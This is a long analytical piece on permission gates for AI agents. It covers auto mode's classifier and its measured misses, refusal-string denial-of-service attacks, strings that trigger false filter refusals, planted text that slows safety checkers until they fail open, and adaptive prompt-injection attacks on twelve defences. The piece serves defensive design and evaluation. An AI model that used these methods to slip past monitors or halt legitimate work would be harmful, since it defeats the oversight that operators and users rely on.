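*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level. Some of the testers' drop might reflect differences between people, because those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

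Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to fix it.

Independent evidence of habituation comes from code review, in which a person decides whether to accept a proposed change to a program. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

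Developers who review generated code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said the same. So did 70% of developers who knew of security incidents involving agents, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These figures are self-reported and don't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness, but they don't support the idea that warning people about attacks makes them check more closely.

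Frequent prompts also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so a tool should not treat it as a sign of growing trust.

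### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and Anthropic's current documentation adds later rules. In simplified form, an action goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code compares the action with rules that the user or their company has set. A rule can block it, allow it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command, because they would bypass the later steps.
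2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder are mostly exempt from further checks. Protected files are an exception.
3. The second model, called the classifier, examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. In the first stage it gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
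5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The first stage is fast but flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage runs only on the flagged actions and reduces this to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

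The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block. According to Anthropic, most are soft denials, which a user can override by asking for the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Hard denials apply whatever the user asks. The built-in hard denial blocks sending private data out, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

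A hard denial is a written instruction, so it works only if the model reading it recognises that it applies. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a blocking rule in ordinary code. A rule that matches only the text of a command can still miss it, because an agent can write the same command in another form. For instance, a rule that forces an approval prompt for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between the two words.

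### What the second model reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool outputs from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it. This problem can be serious. In the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed nearly everything. Anthropic removes the tool outputs because injected instructions arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address, and the agent follows it. The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send passwords to an address the user didn't mention, and can block it.

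An attacker has to make the agent propose something that resembles the user's request. A separate detector scans tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. With auto mode on, none of the 720 injection attempts in an outside test succeeded, though a later attack did.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the explanations and tool outputs made it worse at catching overreaching actions. Given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

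In the chosen design, the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, so it can't always trace the details of a proposed action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell where the number came from, because the list of jobs and their owners was in a tool output. Anthropic has used ordinary code to restore a few such facts. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. An outsider's text can't easily influence such a narrow fact, but a full tool output could carry an outsider's instructions.

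The design also makes the user's messages the most important cue. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode with instructions meant to make the agent propose certain actions. The classifier blocked some of these actions when the instructions were in the system message, but allowed all of them when the instructions were in the user's input. This is mostly intended, but it makes pasting unread text more dangerous, because the classifier may treat an instruction in that text as the user's consent.

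Anyone who can edit the file of standing instructions can also add text that the classifier reads. Anthropic fixed a similar weakness by ignoring auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could have supplied its own exceptions.

### Measured errors

Tests of auto mode have produced very different error rates.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
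|---|---|---|
| 10,000 everyday actions by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| 253 actions in AmPermBench | 81% | 19.8% |

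The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". A person's click has the same weakness, because it can resemble consent without covering the action.

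Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had not seen these attacks, the result is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks it already knew about.

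### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode using AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that were deliberately vague about their limits. The user might ask the agent to cancel stale jobs, delete old branches or stored files, or restart faulty services. In each case, some possible targets belonged to the task and others that looked much the same did not.

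The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and 89 of the 111 safe actions (80.2%). The likelihood ratio is about 1, so in these cases auto mode's approval gave almost no information about whether an action was safe.

Part of the failure came from the exemption for file edits. In this test, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the proper command for deleting an entry, it often edited the list directly, and the classifier never examined the edit. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the unsafe ones. Anthropic exempts file edits because developers can review them later through version control, but later review helps less when an edit immediately cancels somebody's job.

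The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined, allowing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and 68.1% of the safe ones. In many cases it probably lacked the facts it needed, because only tool outputs showed which of several similar-looking jobs or files belonged to the user. It also seems to have relied partly on how sweeping a command looked, since it missed 94.4% of the unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Differences between the tasks explain some of that gap.

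The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic measured overreach that occurred naturally in its employees' work, whereas Ji and colleagues built cases around the exact boundary of what a user had authorised. They also counted edits exempt from the classifier's check as misses. Their test was artificial, with one agent model, one run per request and a language model as the main judge, which agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled actions. They ran it in April 2026, before the work with Apollo, so the current classifier might do better. But edits to ordinary project files still skip the check, so a company whose agents control live systems through such files should expect results closer to those from AmPermBench than to those from everyday programming.

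### Showing the real effect

A person answering a permission prompt usually lacks some of the relevant facts. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command to run a project's setup script, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a command that removes a project's temporary build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, whose build instructions are written differently, the identical command deletes the source code and its history. Even a careful approver cannot tell from the command alone which will happen.

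Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection, after saving its state. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's task and either keeps the result or restores the saved state. In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. (One of the six was auto mode, but with a different company's model as the classifier, so the result does not measure Anthropic's product.)

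Caper gives up some of the protection that auto mode gets from ignoring tool outputs. Its approver reads file changes and tool outputs that an attacker may have written, and is protected only by an instruction to treat them as evidence. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves the container, so it cannot safely try out a payment as it can a deletion.

Zhong and colleagues instead have a person review the effects just once. Their file system keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without a prompt for each command. The user is asked in advance only about actions that can't be reversed, such as reading a secret key. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still on hold, so a user could reject them.

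### When a person's approval is still informative

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with the study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because carefully reviewing a few important changes is a different task from clicking through hundreds of prompts. For the invoice assistant, the company can make the manager's approval much more informative than a developer's habitual click.

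Approval requests should be rare. Ordinary code can pay small invoices to known accounts, and the manager needs to see only exceptions such as a new bank account or an unusually large amount. If the manager also has to approve 50 routine payments a day, a dangerous request will look like all the others.

Each approval should also cover only one payee, one account and one amount, and the code should require a new approval if any of them changes. A broader request, such as "Approve today's invoices?", leaves the assistant to decide what the manager has agreed to. Anthropic applies a similar rule to what users type in auto mode, where "you can force-push" is not enough and the user has to name the branch.

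Code should write the approval request from the company's own records, without using the supplier's email or the assistant's summary of it. Otherwise, a fraudster can get a reason for the new account number and a discount that is about to expire into the request. The manager may still need to read the email, but the screen should show it separately from the facts the company has checked.

Finally, the request should describe the real effect of the action. For example, it should state that the payment will send $88,000 to an account the company has never paid, that the supplier's previous invoices were paid to a different account, and that nobody has confirmed the change by telephone. A prompt that only names a familiar supplier and asks for approval hides the change of account.

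A person is also more useful as a second check if they have information that the first check lacked. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers, who saw only the ordinary prompts, blocked six of those. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. A manager may add equally little by looking at the same invoice as the assistant, but can learn that the account number is false by telephoning the supplier.

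## Triggers that make an AI refuse or stop

Somebody may profit when an AI refuses to pay a doubtful invoice, even though refusing seems the safe choice. A supplier gains if the company stops paying a rival, and a dishonest employee gains if an automated audit ends before it reaches the forged expenses. Either can bring this about by raising a false alarm, without forging permission for anything.

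Fork-tailed drongos, which are African birds, follow pied babblers, meerkats and other animals around the Kalahari Desert and call out when they see a predator. The other animals run for cover when they hear the call, and they can spend more time feeding because the drongo is keeping watch. But when one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take the food the animal abandons. For *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) watched 64 drongos for 847.5 hours and recorded 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food made up 23% of what the drongos ate by weight.

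Victims respond less to an alarm call that is repeated. The researchers played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers. The birds went back to feeding sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same, but not if the third was of a different type. Drongos take advantage of this by varying their calls. Each has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, most of them copied from other species, and in 151 repeated attempts on the same kind of victim, drongos changed the call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and the next theft was more likely to succeed when they did.

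The babblers are acting sensibly. Suppose being caught by a predator is as bad for a babbler as losing 1,000 meals. By the threshold rule, it should then flee as long as more than about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so thieves can raise many false alarms and it should still flee. An AI system that guards against a disaster is in the same position, since even a weak alarm justifies stopping.

### Anthropic's test string

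Anthropic runs automated filters on Claude's output as the model produces it. If a filter detects a policy breach, the response stops, possibly mid-sentence, and the application receives a code meaning "refusal". Developers need to check that their software handles this, so a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a fixed string of characters to use as a test prompt instead of a dangerous request.

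The string also worked when it came from somebody else. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could put it, including a form field, a support ticket, a wiki page that the application looks up, a tool's output and a shared chat. Anyone who could write to one of these could halt a workflow that depended on Claude's answer. To forge the trigger, an attacker only had to copy a line from public documentation.

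The halt could also outlast the attack, because an application sends the earlier conversation with every call. If the application saved the message containing the string, Claude refused every later request until somebody removed that message or cleared the history, which could disable a long-running assistant for days.

Some people used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam from language models, added it to every page of a blog. The string worked only in certain parts of a page, and Claude often read an older stored copy without it. A reader asked whether the string would also make Claude refuse to work on a code repository, and Aphyr thought it would. Frichette also lists a case of malware that used the string, presumably to stop analysts from examining the malware with Claude.

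Others planted the refusal string as a prank. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom, an AI agent built on Claude, describes what happened after someone put the string on its Wikipedia talk page. The agent fetched that page on a schedule, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, so the agent's maintainer first suspected the agent's own behaviour and removed its Wikipedia task. This did not help, probably because the string was already in the saved context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The maintainer then cleared the context and added code that replaces the string before the model can read it.

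A forced stop can also help the dishonest employee keep a document from being checked. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers an automated audit that asks a model which checks to run on a document. If the document contains the string, the model stops before any check runs, and the record can look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends marking such a document "assessment incomplete" and examining it by another method.

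Frichette calls all this a risk of careless integration, not a vulnerability in Claude. That understates Anthropic's responsibility, because many agents mostly read untrusted text. Anthropic could have put the test in a separate field of the request, which no web page or email can reach. One of Aphyr's readers expected it to do something similar.

By May 2026, Anthropic had removed the string from its documentation (*Streaming refusals*), and Frichette reports that the string no longer caused a refusal. But the documentation still tells developers to remove the offending message or clear the conversation after a refusal, so text that triggers the real filters can keep an application blocked in the same way. An attacker now has to find such text, and Olejnik notes that ordinary safety keywords are less predictable than the string was.

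Anthropic now gives a reason with each refusal and lets developers automatically retry the request on another Claude model. But its servers still return a refusal as a successful response and list a refused item in a batch job as "succeeded", so software that checks only for errors will miss both kinds of refusal.

### Provoking a safety filter

Even without an attacker, safety filters and models refuse some harmless requests. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often cause these refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that models do not effectively separate the harmless requests they refuse from malicious ones in their internal representations. An attacker can also cause these refusals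 on purpose.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short pieces of text that would make a filter reject any harmless request they were added to. They started from an openly harmful request and repeatedly swapped and deleted words, keeping versions that were shorter and less obviously harmful but still triggered the filter. Using a copy of Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety filter from Meta, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block more than 97% of requests. Banning a list of toxic words made the strings longer but no less effective.

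Attackers who could only send queries and read the answers blocked about 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3, but fewer than 16% on GPT-4o. Strings found by attacking Llama Guard 3 hardly worked on GPT-4o. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap suggests that how easily an attacker can cause refusals depends heavily on the filter.

In this study, the attacker had to alter the template that the victim's software adds to each request, for example through phishing or a software flaw. The invoice assistant may be easier to attack. If its filter reads the manager's request and a supplier's email together, the supplier can add text to the filter's input just by sending an email.

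Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences, one of which makes random changes to the text. Both made the attack less successful at causing false alarms, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of ordinary ones.

### Keeping the gate busy

An attacker can also prevent a gate from reaching any verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked language models that check an agent's actions before they run. These models usually work through a list of risks, weigh the evidence for each and then answer. The attackers planted text that imitated and extended this procedure, and the checking model carried out the extra analysis as part of its check.

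Across eight models, the planted text made the safety check 13 to 63 times longer. Six earlier methods lengthened it by at most 20%. Some of them planted unrelated puzzles, which a model told to assess safety mostly ignores. A common injection detector gave the new text a score close to zero.

A designer can set a time limit, but then has to decide what happens when it runs out. A gate *fails open* if it allows the action when it cannot reach a verdict, and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. Zhou and colleagues tried both on a mock online shop with the attack hidden in its pages, using a limit of 30 seconds:

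| Condition | Shopping tasks completed | What happened to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | They took 1.3 seconds per step |
| Attack, failing open | 6 of 10 | 17 timed out, and those actions went ahead unchecked |
| Attack, failing closed | 3 of 10 | 34 timed out, which blocked 34 of 55 actions |

With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six could easily be chance. The timeouts are more informative. When the gate failed open, the agent entered payment details and completed a purchase even though ten of the eleven checks had timed out. So an attacker who wants a forged payment to go through may start by slowing the gate until its checks time out, and one who wants to stop business can do the same to a gate that fails closed.

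A poisoned page can also affect other agents and later sessions. When several agents shared one checking model, a single check took over 12 minutes, and agents with nothing wrong in their own work waited about two minutes for their turn. Poisoned documentation in a project raised a programming agent's estimated checking time from about 2 minutes to 59 minutes per task. The text stayed in the project for later sessions to read, and it caused false high-risk ratings that would have blocked legitimate work.

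Zhou and colleagues' results do not clearly support their claim that a more capable checking model can be more vulnerable because it follows the planted procedure more faithfully. In the shop test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of about 7 and the older, simpler GPT-4o-mini by a factor of about 28, although the planted text had been tuned on a different model.

A gate that never receives the planted text should largely avoid this attack. Auto mode's classifier, for example, does not receive tool outputs, though the agent may still copy some of the planted text into the action it proposes. Ordinary code that compares an account number with a register is even safer, because its running time does not depend on how an email is worded.

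### Requests to be more careful

An unexpected request for caution may be genuine. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, gives a rule for requests whose source Claude cannot verify. When part of a user's message is presented as coming from the operator, the company that built the application, Claude should give it no more trust than it gives the user if it would unlock something Claude doesn't do by default. Claude can be less wary if the request is to be safer or more cautious. For example, if the operator allows cursing but an unverified message in the user's turn asks Claude not to curse, Claude can follow that request.

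The rule makes sense because a user can already ask Claude not to curse, so they gain nothing by pretending to be the operator when they ask. They might gain a lot by falsely claiming to have permission.

This argument doesn't cover strangers. A supplier has no right to stop the company from paying a competitor, so the supplier's email shouldn't be able to stop the payment either. Under a separate rule in the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and tool results as information. If an email claims that another supplier is under investigation, Claude can pass the warning to the manager without obeying an order to refuse that supplier's invoices. The test string had more power than either rule would give it, since it stopped Claude even when it appeared on a web page.

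OpenAI's *Model Spec* gets similar results from its ranking of roles, without a special rule for caution. If an operator permits cursing and a user asks the model not to curse, the model can follow the user's request because it is compatible with the operator's permission. Permission forged in a user's message has only the user's authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this ranking in the August 2026 update.

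The April 2025 version does favour caution in one situation. The model should default to inaction when two of OpenAI's highest-level principles conflict. This is sensible if doing nothing causes little harm, but an attacker could try to write text that makes two principles seem to conflict.

Both companies' rules limit the harm from forged permission, but alarms are still easy to forge without breaking into anything. Suppose the finance manager pastes in a supplier's message containing an instruction, supposedly from the developer, to hold all payments until further notice. If the model fails to notice that the instruction is part of the pasted text, either company's rules allow it to hold the payments, because a manager is entitled to ask for that.

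Anthropic's rule is still a good default for a chat assistant, where a false request for caution usually leads to a less useful answer. It is riskier for an agent in the middle of a task. Askell and colleagues want Claude to stop when Anthropic genuinely asks it to, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful, but they also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Blocking an action can also prolong harm. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) describes runs in which an automated check denied an agent's attempt to end a harmful process.

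A company is safer if its agents can stop only the processes they started, and the people in charge have a separate way to stop everything else. If agents could stop anything without a check, an attacker could use one to shut down other people's work.

### How much to stop

The cheaper a stop is, the less an attacker gains by causing one. Suppose the invoice assistant handles 200 invoices in a morning, and a suspicious phrase in one email suggests that its $88,000 invoice is forged. Holding that invoice costs $4.40 in clerk's time, while stopping the whole run sends all 200 to the clerk and costs $880. If the alarm is real, either response saves $88,000. By the threshold rule, holding the invoice is worthwhile if at least about 1 in 20,000 such alarms is real, while stopping the run is worthwhile only if at least about 1 in 100 is real. If 1 in 1,000 is real, the assistant should hold that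 invoice and process the rest.

The application has to isolate the offending text to carry on safely. It can process each email in a separate session, so that a refusal affects only one invoice, and keep the email out of the saved history. Removing just the suspicious phrase is less reliable, because the filter that saved the Wikipedia agent recognises one known string and an attacker can use a different one. Deleting a phrase can also remove the evidence that an invoice is forged, so the application should keep the original for the clerk.

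Isolation limits the cost of each false alarm, but not the number an attacker can cause. A thousand such emails would cost $4,400 to review. Ordinary code should therefore first check whether invoices match a known supplier and an open purchase order, and set aside those that don't so that the clerk doesn't have to read each one.

A person still needs to know that the session stopped. The alert should come from the application's own code, since a session that has ended cannot report anything. It should name the email that caused the problem and list any unfinished work. The clerk would learn to ignore the alerts if there were too many, so the application should group those from the same source.

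Flower and colleagues suggest that animals able to recognise individual callers could resist drongos' false alarms by judging each caller's record across all its calls. A company can likewise count false alarms by verified sender instead of by wording. This works for established suppliers, but a stranger can get a new email address free, so the company should count false alarms from all unknown senders together.

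Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on the action, so one setting for the whole assistant would be wrong. The table gives a suitable default for when a check times out, returns a refusal or crashes.

| Action | If the check gives no verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an email | Skip it and list it as unread | The manager can open it, and the other summaries are unaffected |
| Pay a small invoice to a known account | Fail open, if code has matched it to a purchase order and the day's total is under a fixed limit | An attack on the model then cannot stop routine payments, and the limit caps the loss |
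| Pay a large invoice or a new account | Fail closed, and telephone the supplier | A wrong payment costs far more than a delay |
| Send a supplier a refusal | Fail closed, and send nothing | Otherwise an attacker could get a valid invoice refused |
| Put a suspicious payment on hold | Fail open, and alert the clerk | The clerk can release it later |
| Audit past invoices | Record the audit as incomplete and use another method | A missing verdict is not a pass |

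Payment software should treat holding an invoice and refusing it as separate actions. Both leave the supplier unpaid for now, but a hold is easy to reverse, while a refusal may start a dispute or end a contract. If the software sends a refusal whenever it cannot approve a payment, an attacker who blocks the approval check can make the company reject invoices from its own suppliers.

Even a hold becomes harmful if it lasts too long, so each one needs a deadline and a named person to deal with it. If a supplier offers a discount for prompt payment, the deadline should fall before the discount expires. If the deadline is missed, the invoice should go to somebody more senior. If the money were released instead, an attacker could get paid by keeping the clerk busy.

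Sometimes the company will need to stop all payments at once, for instance if a thief has changed the supplier register. The finance manager should be able to do this with a button on the approval screen, which sends the order directly to the payment code. An emailed request to stop payments can alert the manager, but it should not trigger the stop itself.

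## Testing a trigger against attackers who adapt

Drongos steal food by raising false alarms, but African cuckoos also trick them by laying eggs in their nests and leaving them to raise the chicks. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) report that the cuckoos' eggs match drongo eggs almost perfectly on average. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched, yet they predict that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs.

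Drongos can do this because their own eggs vary from female to female. Each female lays one type of egg all her life, but across the population the eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Biologists call these individual patterns egg *signatures*. Cuckoos produce the whole range too, but any one cuckoo egg closely matches the eggs in only a few nests. A drongo can compare each egg with her own, so she doesn't need to know what cuckoo eggs look like.

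The 93.7% comes from a simulation. Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's and recorded which eggs the birds removed. They then used the results to predict what would happen to cuckoo eggs in randomly chosen nests. A cuckoo that could pick a nest with matching eggs would do better.

### What slows a mimic

A host bird's egg signature has to be consistent as well as distinctive, or she will reject her own eggs. Caves and colleagues (2021) found that host species tend to improve one of these properties or the other (*Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*). Stoddard and colleagues add that a signature should be complex enough to be hard to reproduce (their theory is summarised in *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?*). A company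 can get all three properties by agreeing a separate cryptographic key with each supplier. A key stolen from one supplier then can't be used to impersonate the others.

Checking several features at once also makes mimicry harder. Drongos' decisions depended on the overall difference between two egg patterns, and no single feature gave cuckoo eggs away. Tawny-flanked prinias, which are African warblers, use colour and at least three features of the pattern. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) reports that they rejected 63 of 125 foreign eggs in experiments.

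Clear-cut features work better than gradual ones. The eggs of another warbler, the zitting cisticola, are blue or white, with markings that are small or large and pale or dark. In experiments reported in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in at least one of these categories and accepted 35 of 38 that differed in none. Dixit and colleagues estimate that cisticolas accept 15.2% of real parasites' eggs, while prinias, whose eggs vary gradually, accept 34.7%. The cisticolas also rejected fewer of their own eggs, so they made fewer errors of both kinds. A gate gets the same advantage when it checks an account number for an exact match in a register instead of scoring how genuine an invoice looks.

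Hosts can also keep changing their signatures. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, compared 414 prinia eggs with 162 eggs of their parasite, the cuckoo finch, laid between 1970 and 2020. Both species' egg patterns became more complex at similar rates. A statistical test based on complexity identified the species of 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones, so the mimics had made no detectable progress. The study is correlational, though the researchers found no convincing explanation other than coevolution.

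Somebody attacking an AI system can change a few words and try again, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas a cuckoo cannot repaint an egg after a drongo throws it out. Variation between companies therefore gives little protection if the attacker can experiment on the company they want to rob. It gives none if every company relies on the same model to recognise forgeries, because the same forgery would then work on all of them.

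### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

An *adaptive attack* is one designed, or found by search, with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. The second was a language model trained by rewarding its successful attacks. The third kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the most promising ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public competition. All four proposed attacks, saw how well they did, and used the results to propose better ones.

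| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% on each |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% on MetaSecAlign, 100% on the others |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, more than 90% on the others |
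| Hidden test of the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt on Data Sentinel, up to 95% on MELON |

Ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Attacks on MELON show that keeping a defence's procedure secret may add little protection. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing about the second run, because some injections happened to work only alongside the real request. When the attacker knew the design, it wrote injections that told the model to behave innocently during the dummy task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

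People were the best attackers. On a subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, including the filters' confidence scores, so their results show that these defences can fail, but not what resources a real criminal would need.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

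Newer models resist ready-made attacks very well. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started mostly with injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. Replayed unchanged, these succeeded on 0.49–4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising each failed attack based on the agent's response. Success rose to 31% on Claude Sonnet 5, 65% on GPT-5.5 and 79–95% on five other models. Attacks that had to change something, such as by making a payment, were harder but still succeeded 8% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 29% on GPT-5.5.

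In a separate test, Chen and colleagues also asked each model whether a page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed an injection, it correctly flagged that injection when asked. A designer who tests only whether a model can recognise attacks would therefore overestimate its ability to resist them.

A test's result also depends on who attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents in eight teams that shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. The agents tried to get the target to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor, so the target couldn't resist just by refusing to do harm. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which every attempt failed.

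| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks perfect against the weaker attacker but fails in a third of the scenarios when the attacker is stronger and has a larger budget. Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so its products may do better.

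Attacks also succeeded more often when the attackers could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios at 150 attempts when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it without prepared strategies, but only 5% when the attackers could reuse saved ones.

Other defences have weakened less against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy outside the model, did better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. But the adaptive result comes from a single handmade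 attack, and Progent roughly halved the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed in two of the test applications.

*AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to determine whether the user's request or outside text caused each tool call. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded 7–10% of the time. Every successful attack had a goal that could pass for a step in the user's task. A supplier's change of bank details would also look like such a step.

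### What 720 failures can prove

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

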